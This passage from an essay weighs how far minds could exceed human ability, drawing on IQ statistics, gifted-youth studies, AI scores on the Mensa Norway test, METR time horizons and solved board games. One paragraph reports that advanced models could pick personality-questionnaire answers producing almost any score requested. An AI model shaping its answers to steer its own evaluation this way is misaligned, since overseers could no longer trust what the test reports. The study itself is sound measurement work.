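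We also can't infer much about what is possible from a narrow human range. Suppose ability depends on 10,000 independent influences, each as likely to help as not, and a person's level is the number that help. Ability would then follow a bell curve almost perfectly, with a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50. The luckiest of 8 billion people would have a level of about 5,320, and nobody who has ever lived would have come close to the maximum of 10,000, which is 100 standard deviations above the mean.

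In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hsu suggested that a person with the favourable version of every relevant gene variant might be about 100 standard deviations above average, which would correspond to an IQ of more than 1,000. He added that it wasn't clear whether IQ scores mean anything in that range. His estimate assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up far beyond any combination that exists in nature. Some variants may interfere with each other, and a brain may run into other constraints long before it has all of them.

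The AI researcher François Chollet has criticised the phrase "an IQ of 10,000". Such a score would be 660 standard deviations above the mean. As a rank, it would put someone first in a population whose size has more than 94,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. As a ratio IQ, it would describe a ten-year-old who performs like an average 1,000-year-old.

We could instead extend a single raw measurement in a straight line. If adults can repeat seven digits on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, then an IQ of 10,000, which is 660 standard deviations above the mean, corresponds to about 1,000 digits. A phone can store far more than that, so on this measure phones already have an "IQ" well above 10,000, but we learn almost nothing about how well they reason. At most, "an IQ of 10,000" is shorthand for "far more capable than any person", and anyone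 who uses it still has to say at which tasks.

### Whether ability differences still matter at the top

High scores can be useful even without a proper unit. Even a roughly correct ranking of very able people lets us check whether those who rank higher go on to achieve more. Some people believe that ability stops mattering above a threshold, often put at an IQ of 120, and some use this to argue that intelligence beyond the human level would bring little benefit.

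Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins in 1971. The study avoids low test ceilings by giving children aged about 12 or 13 the SAT, an American university entrance exam meant for students several years older. Children who would all get nearly perfect marks on a test for their own age get widely different scores on the SAT.

In *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (2010), Kimberley Robertson, David Lubinski and colleagues divided about 2,400 people in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning into quarters by their scores at about age 13. More than 25 years later, those in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, scientific publications, patents and a high income. The cutoff for the top 1% corresponds to an IQ of about 135, so even the bottom quarter was well above the supposed threshold beyond which more ability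 stops mattering.

This could be partly because high scorers get into better courses and stay in education longer. A 2008 study of 1,586 participants by Gregory Park, Lubinski and Camilla Benbow addressed this by comparing people with the same highest degree. Among those with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees or doctorates, people with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have published scientific work or obtained a patent.

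Matthew Makel and colleagues (2016) studied an even more select group, 259 people whom a different talent search had identified as in the top 1 in 10,000, or an IQ of about 156. By the age of 40, 37% had doctorates, 9% held patents and 7.5% had academic tenure. These rates are very high, but most of the group had none of the three. The participants in all these studies also came from families who entered their children in talent searches, and a child who scores well on a mathematics test at 13 may simply like mathematics more. The results support the claim that ability still improves the odds within the top 1%, but they don't show how large the effect of ability alone is.

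*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, by Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris (2021), is the broadest test in ordinary populations. It used four representative studies that followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. People with higher ability in youth tended to do better later in life on most measures of education, work and health. The relationships were mostly linear, and allowing for curves explained only about 0.1% more of the variance on average. There was no threshold above which higher scores stopped helping.

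This is strong evidence against a threshold at 120, but much weaker evidence about extreme ability. In a representative sample of that size, we'd expect about 66 people at 145 or above and only one or two at 160 or above, so a levelling-off that began at 150 would be almost impossible to detect.

*The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol, 2023) seems to find the opposite. It compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

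Brown and his colleagues asked how well people of a given ability do, while Keuschnigg and his colleagues asked how able people with a given income are. Both patterns can hold at once. Extra height improves a man's chances of playing professional basketball, but the best-paid players are not the tallest. Similarly, higher ability could keep improving a person's chances of a good income while luck, family connections or willingness to take risks determines who gets the largest incomes.

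The Swedish result therefore shows that very high pay is poor evidence of very high ability, not that ability stops being useful. Wages are also an incomplete measure of achievement, since a mathematician who solves a famous problem may earn less than a mediocre fund manager.

### A single number describes able people less well

Spearman reported in 1927 that mental tests correlate less strongly among able people than among less able ones, and compared this to the law of diminishing returns in economics. This is another weakness of high IQs, because it means that *g*, the general factor, explains less of the variation in able people's scores. In 1989 Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel divided people who had taken the Wechsler tests into ability groups and found correlations roughly twice as high in the lowest group as in the highest. *Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, a 2017 meta-analysis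 by Diego Blum and Heinz Holling, pooled the published research and found the same pattern overall.

According to process overlap theory, once a person's attention and working memory are good enough not to hold them back on every test, their scores depend more on separate skills with words, shapes or numbers. Two people with an IQ of 140 should therefore tend to differ more in their strengths than two people with an IQ of 70.

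The tests themselves may cause part of the weakening in correlations at high ability. If a vocabulary test has too few hard words, able people bunch together near the top, and their scores can't correlate strongly with anything. Aja Murray and colleagues showed in 2013 that test features like this can produce weaker correlations even when the underlying abilities are equally connected at every level. The weakening is probably real to some degree, but its size is uncertain, and nobody can extend it beyond the human range to predict how uneven a more capable mind's abilities would be.

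### AI systems that take IQ tests

Maxim Lott, who runs the website TrackingAI, began giving the Mensa Norway test to chatbots in 2024. *AIs ranked by IQ* describes his early attempts with GPT-4, which sometimes reasoned correctly but misread the pictures. So he described all 35 puzzles in words, precisely enough that a smart blind person could in theory draw them. GPT-4 then averaged 13 correct answers over two attempts, for an estimated IQ of 85. Answering all 35 correctly gives the maximum score of 145, so each additional correct answer between these scores adds about 2.7 IQ points on average.

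The scores have risen quickly. In April 2026, according to Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?*, two AI models shared first place on the public test with 145. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* had already reported a score of 150 that month and compared it to the level often associated with Einstein. But Mensa Norway's scale stops at 145, so no human test-taker could have scored 150.

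Models may have seen the answers during training, because the puzzles and discussions of them are on the internet. Lott therefore wrote new questions and kept them offline, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. The difference in scores was large at first. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the offline one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. In July 2026, several versions of GPT-5.6 reached 136 on the offline test, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026).

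Memorised answers can't easily explain a 20-point rise in fifteen months on unpublished questions, so the models have probably become much better at puzzles of this type. They may still have an unfair advantage, because their training data can contain many similar puzzles, while the human norms come from people who have seen few. Models can also learn how a test works without memorising its questions. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on questionnaires about personality and values. The models could nearly always identify the trait a question was meant to measure, and the more advanced ones could choose answers that produced almost any score they were asked for. This is less of a problem for reasoning puzzles, because knowing the purpose of a question doesn't reveal its answer.

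The format of the puzzles can matter more than the choice of model. TrackingAI shows the original images to models that can process them and describes the puzzles in words to the others, as Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) explains. If a model refuses a question, the site may ask it up to ten times and count the latest answer. Some models take the test both ways. Ekonomim's table for April 2026 includes these results:

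| Model | Puzzles in words | Puzzles as images |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the two test formats differ by 72 points, almost five standard deviations. The lower score, 73, may come from a fault in how the site ran the test, since Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports that an OpenAI Pro model with the same public score reached 130 offline. But Claude Opus 4.6's scores differ by 48 points in the other direction. These scores can't all measure a single reasoning ability, because the puzzles require the same reasoning in both formats.

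Psychologists have a name for the condition that would let us read a model's score as we read a person's. A test has *measurement invariance* if two test-takers with the same underlying ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, state it as

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\ g) = F(X \mid \xi = y).$$

A person and a language model with the same underlying ability should have the same probability of giving any particular set of answers on a test. If GPT-4 reasoned as well as some people in 2024 but scored lower than they did on the picture version because it misread the pictures, the test did not meet this condition.

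Sühr and colleagues compare using human tests on AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. The comparison is a little too strong for puzzles, because a model that solves 30 of them really has solved 30. However, we can't infer the model's other abilities from that score as we would for a person.

The clearest failures of invariance so far come from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which models agreed both with statements and with their opposites, and in which the five personality factors usual in humans didn't appear. Translating a question could change its score by 5% to 20%. Puzzles may be less vulnerable to these problems because they have correct answers, but researchers would have to check this.

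A deviation IQ is also hard to apply to a language model because it ranks a person within an age group, and a model doesn't belong to one. The same raw score gave the woman of 25 an IQ of 115 and the man of 75 an IQ of 125, and we have no reason to choose either age group for a chatbot. Some parts of the standard tests make little sense for a machine. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) gave several models parts of the Wechsler adult test but left out processing speed, because there was no clear way to test it and compare the results fairly with people's. Without that part, the researchers couldn't calculate a full IQ for any model.

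A person's IQ score of 136 predicts many things the test didn't measure, because human abilities tend to correlate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that puzzle-solving correlates with broader ability in at most one species, so a high score in a non-human isn't evidence of general intelligence. We can also rely on a person who solves very hard puzzles to answer easy questions the same way twice. Google DeepMind has built a test called Humanity's First Exam to check whether AI models also answer simple questions consistently when someone repeats a question or changes it slightly (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*).

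## Comparing minds on many bounded dimensions

Kelly's first claim is that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. If he is right, it is pointless to ask how much smarter than a human a mind could be. In The Technium, he argues that if intelligence were a single quantity, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by it, but nobody has evidence for such a ranking. He compares the idea of a single ranking to the old ladder of evolution, which put fish on a low rung and humans at the top, although every living species has been evolving for the same length of time.

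The animals are good evidence that we can't rank every mind on one scale. But some pairs may still have an obvious order, as a gorilla and an earthworm do.

### When one mind is better at everything

Leike and Hutter's idea of dominance between agents also works if we replace environments with dimensions. One mind *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used this idea to answer Kelly on the CITP blog. A centre fielder in baseball has to run, throw, judge pitches, hit accurately and hit with power. Every centre fielder in the major leagues is far better than Felten at each of these, so all of them are better centre fielders than he is, even though the position requires many separate skills.

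A reader of the blog objected that we know the component skills of a centre fielder and can measure them, but can't do the same for intelligence. This makes it harder to check whether one mind dominates another, but it doesn't make the comparison meaningless. An ordinal scale is enough to establish dominance, because we only need to know which mind is better on each dimension, not by how much.

How often one mind dominates another depends on how abilities go together. Suppose we pick two minds at random, and their levels on $n$ dimensions are independent. The first mind has an even chance of being better on any one dimension, so its chance of being better on all of them is $(1/2)^n$. The second mind has the same chance, which gives

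$$P(\text{either dominates}) = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{1-n}.$$

With two dimensions, the chance is 50%. With ten it is 1 in 512, or about 0.2%, and with a hundred it is less than 1 in 10<sup>29</sup>. On these assumptions Kelly is almost right, since one mind would hardly ever be better than another on every dimension.

But human abilities aren't independent. Suppose they follow bell curves and every pair correlates at 0.5, which is close to the average for mental tests. The gap between two people on each dimension then behaves like a random number for that dimension minus a random number shared by all the dimensions. A given person is ahead on every dimension only if the shared number is the smallest of the $n+1$ numbers, which has a chance of $1/(n+1)$, so the chance that either person dominates is $2/(n+1)$. For ten dimensions that is 18%, about 90 times the figure for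 independent abilities. With a correlation of 0.8, about what Zhu found between AI benchmarks, the chance is 46%.

A large advantage on every dimension has the same effect, even if the dimensions are uncorrelated. If one of the two minds comes from a group whose average is three standard deviations higher on each of ten independent dimensions, it has an 84% chance of being ahead on all ten. Even without a theory of intelligence, we can say that most adults are better than most toddlers at nearly every mental task.

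Kelly also predicts that AI systems will exceed us in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He correctly points out that after two centuries of industrial machines, no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does. But a machine can have a huge advantage at a task without being better than people at everything. An excavator can't climb stairs or tie a knot, but it digs far more than a person can, and machines like it replaced the people who dug canals with shovels.

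### Weights and stated goals

When each of two minds is better at something, ranking them overall requires deciding how much each ability counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such decision would be arbitrary. They imagine dividing all of cognition into types of task, giving each type a weight, measuring how well a system does at each, and combining the results into one number. They say that even if one such model gave a system a score of 3.56, another model, about equally plausible, would always give it a very different score.

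Three invented minds show where this argument works and where it doesn't:

| | Memory | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Mind B | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Mind C | 0.95 | 0.70 |

With equal weights, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.55. If planning counts twice as much as memory, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.57. But C comes first with any positive weights, because it is ahead of the other two in both columns. More complicated ways of combining the scores don't change this, as long as a higher score in either column never lowers the total.

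Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't expect AI to dominate us. They think that as long as AI systems work differently from brains, people will probably keep some advantages, even over machines that do well across a wide range of academic tasks. Present systems fit this description. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, asked models to design new tests of AI and to score philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the new tests useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did. These results are only about the models of 2026, and a different architecture doesn't guarantee that any particular human advantage will last.

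The other way to avoid choosing weights is to ask who achieves a stated goal. If two companies compete to design a better battery, that goal determines how much chemistry, patience and salesmanship matter. Elo ratings do something similar for chess, where the goal is to win. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept this, since they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and treat it as relative to the goals and environments of interest. Their argument counts against a universal score for minds, but it leaves open how far another mind could outperform a human at a particular task. That depends on how the mind's separate abilities combine.

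### How ten modest advantages combine

Suppose a project has ten parts, each depending on a different ability, and a mind's level on an ability is its chance of getting that part right. These levels can't exceed 1, and because they have a true zero, their ratios are meaningful, unlike those of IQ scores. Suppose also that humans have a level of 0.6 on all ten abilities and an AI system has a level of 0.8, halfway between humans and the limit.

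If each part of a task has value by itself, like the questions in a quiz, the overall result is proportional to the average score. The system gets eight parts right for every six that a human does, so it does 1.33 times as well. A mind at the limit would do 1.67 times as well as a human.

If the project fails unless all ten parts are right, and the parts succeed or fail independently, the results follow the product instead. The system's advantage is then

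$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.6}\right)^{10} \approx 18,$$

and the advantage of a mind at the limit is

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.6}\right)^{10} \approx 165.$$

Humans would complete 0.6% of such projects, the system 10.7%, and a perfect mind all of them. The system is only a third better than a human on each dimension, but it would complete about 18 times as many projects. Small leads on several bounded abilities can therefore produce a large lead in results.

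A perfect mind would have only a modest advantage if humans were already near the limit on every dimension. If humans had a level of 0.95 on each of the ten dimensions, they would complete 60% of the projects, and a perfect mind could complete only 1.67 times as many. We can't learn how far humans are from the limits by multiplying.

The economist Michael Kremer based a theory of production on products of this kind in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He named it after the O-rings, rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 even though thousands of its other parts worked. In Kremer's model, making an item takes many tasks, and a worker's quality is the share of the item's value that survives that worker's task. These shares multiply, so a small difference in quality at every stage can lead to a large difference in output. Kremer also assumed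 that a firm can't make up for a poor worker by hiring two of them, just as two careless surgeons aren't as good as one careful one.

Multiplying is plausible when one mistake ruins the whole, as in a mathematical proof, a rocket launch or a program that must run without errors. It is much less plausible when someone can find and fix the mistake. Suppose both minds can check each of the ten parts and redo it once if it is wrong. The human's chance of getting a part right rises from 0.6 to 0.84, and the system's from 0.8 to 0.96. The human now completes 17% of projects and the system 66%, so the system's advantage falls from 18 times to 3.8 times. If both can redo a wrong part up to twice, it falls to 1.8 times.

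The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If a mind that gets one part right always gets the other nine right, the human completes 60% of projects and the system 80%, which brings the advantage back to 1.33. Most real tasks probably lie between these extremes, because people notice some of their errors, and a person who understands one part of a project is more likely to understand the next.

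### Why the last percentage point can matter

The product has its largest effects when a task has many steps. If a mind gets each step right with probability $p$, and any error ruins the task, it has an even chance of completing

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps. At 99% success per step, that is about 69 steps. At 99.99%, it is about 6,900.

Both minds score close to 100% on an ordinary test, less than one percentage point apart, but the more reliable one makes a hundredth as many errors and so can complete tasks that are a hundred times as long. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the tasks a mind can complete. Although a success rate can't exceed 100%, this length grows without limit as the rate approaches 100%.

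AI systems seem to have had this kind of problem. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that *agents* (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) failed at longer work more because they struggled to string actions together than because they lacked the skills for single steps.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. To estimate it, researchers give the model many tasks that people have already attempted and fit a curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of the human time. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes an expert two hours.

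Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours by early 2026. Horizons for 80% success are much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the longest on METR's chart in early 2026 was about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

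These estimates have become less certain as the models have improved. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Few tasks in the suite were long enough to challenge the model, and METR had often guessed how long the longest ones would take a person. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report this update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

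The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with allowances for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

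The tasks may also be easier than ordinary work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the original tasks all involved software engineering or research, and that AI abilities vary greatly between types of task. Naam compares the benchmark with two companies' reports on their own staff's work, and finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on METR's data and Epoch's index give horizons 41 and 33 times as long. Naam raised OpenAI's reported figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools, so the gap at OpenAI would be larger without his adjustment.

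Twice the time horizon doesn't mean twice the ability, even though time is measured on a ratio scale, with a true zero. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

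### Whether long tasks are chains of short ones

If long tasks are chains in which every step has to succeed, success rates should fall in a particular way as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord tested this against METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

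$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/T},$$

where $T$ is its 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of doing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of doing Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success.

The model also predicts how much the horizon shortens as we demand more reliability. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio of 0.25 was close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

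People did better on long tasks than they would have with a constant failure rate. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, their success would have fallen to about 6% on six-hour tasks and 0.4% on twelve-hour tasks, but they still succeeded on over 20% of the twelve-hour tasks. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier errors, but also that the data might mix strong and weak performers. In a mixed group, the weak performers fail early, so results on the longest tasks mostly reflect what the strong ones can do.

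Ord has since changed his mind about the agents as well. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis in which an agent's risk of failure falls the further it gets into a task. The formula becomes

$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/T)^k}.$$

The rate of failure is constant if $k$ is 1, as before, and falls over time if $k$ is below 1. The analysis gave values of about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Better models had a lower rate of failure throughout, but their $k$ had hardly changed over the years.

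Under the new formula, agents are more likely to succeed at very long tasks and less likely to succeed at short ones. With $k = 0.6$, an agent succeeds on 6% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 0.1% under the old formula. But its 99% horizon is only about 1/1,160 of its 50% horizon, instead of 1/70. If its 50% horizon is 12 hours, its 99% horizon is 37 seconds instead of about ten minutes. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the new formula does. Ord says we can't tell from the data which is right, so horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain". We therefore know least about the curve at the levels of reliability that many jobs require.

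Data from real work are also evidence against a constant error rate. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents at the company succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of tasks twice as long. With a constant error rate, doubling the length would square the chance of success, reducing it to 21%. The agents may have recovered from some of their errors, or the longer tasks may have been easier per hour. Either way, the simple chain overstates how quickly performance falls as tasks get longer, and therefore how much a small improvement in reliability would help.

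### When a large difference in ability makes no difference

A difference in ability has no effect on results if the task is easy enough for both minds. The two minds from the reliability example also show that it has almost no effect if the task is hard enough:

| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
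| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Practically 0 | 0.005% |

An employer who needed only single steps would have little reason to pay more for the second mind, but the first would be useless for thousand-step tasks. On tasks of a hundred thousand steps, both would fail almost every time. The same two minds can therefore look equal or enormously different, depending on the length of the task used to compare them.

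Payoffs that level off, or *saturate*, are common. Once a translation of a train timetable is correct, it can't get much better, and making a bridge ten times as strong helps no one if it already carries every lorry that crosses it. If most of what people want from intelligence were like this, minds far more capable than ours would change little. But a skill whose payoff has levelled off for one purpose may still be worth improving for another, such as building a much longer bridge.

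A second way to waste an advantage is to have too little of something else. If a pancake recipe needs one egg per batch, a cook with one egg can make only one batch, however much milk there is. In such cases the result depends on the lowest level rather than the average or the product. An AI system might reach the limit of 1 on nine of the ten dimensions but only the human level of 0.6 on the tenth. It would be 1.6 times as good as a human if results depend on the average, 99 times as good if they depend on the product, and no better if they depend on the weakest ability.

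Something outside the mind may also limit results. Kelly's fifth claim is that thinking alone can't cure cancer or explain how cells age, because somebody has to do the experiments. If a treatment takes one year of thinking and three years of trials, a mind that did the thinking instantly would still need the three years, so it would finish only 1.33 times as fast. This assumes it would run the same trials, but a better thinker might need fewer. Noise in the world can also limit results, however good the thinking is.

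The weakest-input case matters for present AI systems because their abilities are uneven. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If a project required success at one task of each kind, and the outcomes were independent, agents working without help would complete about 7% of such projects. If a person did the coding without errors, about 28% would be completed. An AI system can therefore be very useful and still depend on people for the tasks it does badly.

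Felten expects machines to pass people gradually, on one dimension after another, but the machines' results could still change suddenly. If a system has nine abilities at the limit of 1 and a tenth at 0.3, and its results are proportional to its weakest ability, it achieves half as much as a human with 0.6 on all ten. If its developers then raise only the tenth ability to 1, it achieves 1.67 times as much as the human.

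## Games in which the distance from human play to the limit can be measured

We can measure the headroom on an ability only if we know its limit, and for most abilities we don't. But many board games have a best possible way to play, and for a few of them people have found it.

### Why these games have a limit

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), draughts (checkers), chess and Go have no dice or hidden cards, and their rules bring every game to an end. We can therefore work out the value of each position by starting from the end. A finished game is a win, a draw or a loss. One move earlier, a position is a win for the player to move if at least one move wins, a draw if the best available move draws, and a loss if every move loses. Repeating this step back to the start gives every position a value. A perfect player never makes a move that lowers the value of the position, so no opponent, however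 intelligent, can do better against such a player than the starting position allows.

The method works for all four games in principle, but the larger ones have far too many positions:

| Game | Possible positions | Result of perfect play | Best human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | About 5,500 | Draw | Perfect |
| Draughts | 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | Draw | Almost perfect |
| Chess | About 10<sup>44</sup> | Probably a draw | Far below the best programs |
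| Go | About 10<sup>170</sup> | Unknown | Far below the best programs |

People reach the limit in noughts and crosses even though the game has a huge number of strategies. In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that gives a move for every position. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that noughts and crosses has more than 10<sup>567</sup> strategies that differ in how they play. A careful child still never loses, so we can't judge a task's headroom by counting the ways minds can differ at it.

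In draughts, the American mathematician Marion Tinsley came close to the limit. Between 1950 and his death in 1995, he lost about seven games, two of them to Chinook, a program built by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his team. In a 1990 game, Tinsley warned Schaeffer that he would regret Chinook's tenth move, and Chinook resigned 26 moves later. In their 1992 title match, Tinsley won four games, Chinook won two, and they drew 33.

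In 2007 Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that draughts is a draw if both sides play perfectly. They worked backwards to find whether each of the about 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces was a win, a loss or a draw. They then searched forwards from the start until every line of play needed for the proof reached one of those positions. The work began in 1989 and at times used some 200 computers. The proof confirmed that Tinsley had very little room to improve, at least in avoiding defeat, because even a perfect opponent can't beat a player who makes no losing mistakes.

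### Elo ratings and chess

Nobody has solved chess, so we have to compare players with each other rather than with a known perfect player. The usual tool is the *Elo rating*, a number for playing strength named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. If the players have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, player A's expected score per game is

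$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A player rated 70 points below the opponent has an expected score of 40%, which falls to 9% at 400 points below and 1% at 800. Each additional 400 points of difference multiplies the higher-rated player's odds by ten. The predictions depend only on rating differences, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change them.

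The Norwegian grandmaster Magnus Carlsen holds the human record for chess rating, 2882, set in 2014, and in recent years his rating has been around 2840. The free program Stockfish is rated about 3650 on CCRL, a long-running rating list for chess programs. If both numbers were on the same scale, Carlsen would be expected to score about 1% against Stockfish. But his rating comes from games against people and Stockfish's from games against other programs, so equal ratings on the two lists needn't mean equal strength. Strong players stopped playing serious matches against computers on equal terms in the 2000s. The programs are certainly much better than any person, but the exact gap is uncertain.

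Estimates of a perfect player's rating are even less certain. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the moves of rated players with a program's choices, measured how the players' errors fall as ratings rise, and extended the trend to zero errors, which gave a rating of about 3600. That is lower than Stockfish's rating on CCRL, which would be impossible if the two scales matched. Regan's method also treats the program's choices as correct, so it can't detect mistakes that the program makes too.

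A perfect player's rating can't be very far above that of a player who sometimes draws against it. Suppose that chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, and that a program draws nine out of ten games against a perfect player and loses the other. It scores 45%, which puts the perfect player only 35 points higher. A person who drew one game in fifty and lost the rest would score 1%, which would put the perfect player about 800 points higher. Chess ratings would stop rising once nobody could beat the best players, unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a similar curve but has no maximum.

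### Go

Professional Go players used to guess how far they were from perfect play. According to a common story, they said that against a god of Go they would need a handicap of about three stones, placed on the board before the game starts, or four if their lives depended on it. The Japanese champion Hideyuki Fujisawa was more modest, saying that if the god of Go knew a hundred things, he himself knew perhaps six.

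Go programs showed that the modest answers were closer to the truth. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In 2018, the Chinese program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, a two-stone handicap and still beat him. If perfect play were only three stones stronger than the best humans, Fine Art would already have been close to it, but Go programs have become considerably stronger since.

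*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated the strength of KataGo, the best Go program available to the public. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and judges positions, with a search through possible continuations. The network without the search had an estimated rating of 2738, about the level of a weak professional. When KataGo searched roughly 500 positions per move, its estimated rating was 4500. The best human player was rated 3845 and would be expected to score about 2% against KataGo with that much search.

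In their tests, each doubling of the search added a similar number of Elo points, with no clear levelling off. If KataGo had been close to perfect, the gains should have shrunk, so the result suggests that even a program far above the best human still had considerable room to improve. However, the researchers had to use a chain of comparisons to link programs that had never played people to human ratings. They assumed that Elo differences add up along the chain, which their main finding casts doubt on.

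### The spinning top

Elo ratings work only if strength is mostly *transitive*, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The standard counterexample is rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, so no single ranking can describe the three moves.

Czarnecki and colleagues propose that games people enjoy combine both patterns in the shape of a spinning top. Height represents strength, and higher strategies generally beat lower ones. Width represents how many strategies of about the same strength beat one another in circles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to almost everything. It is wide in the middle, where a player can be good against one style and bad against another. It narrows again towards the upper end because stronger players have fewer weaknesses for a particular style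 to exploit.

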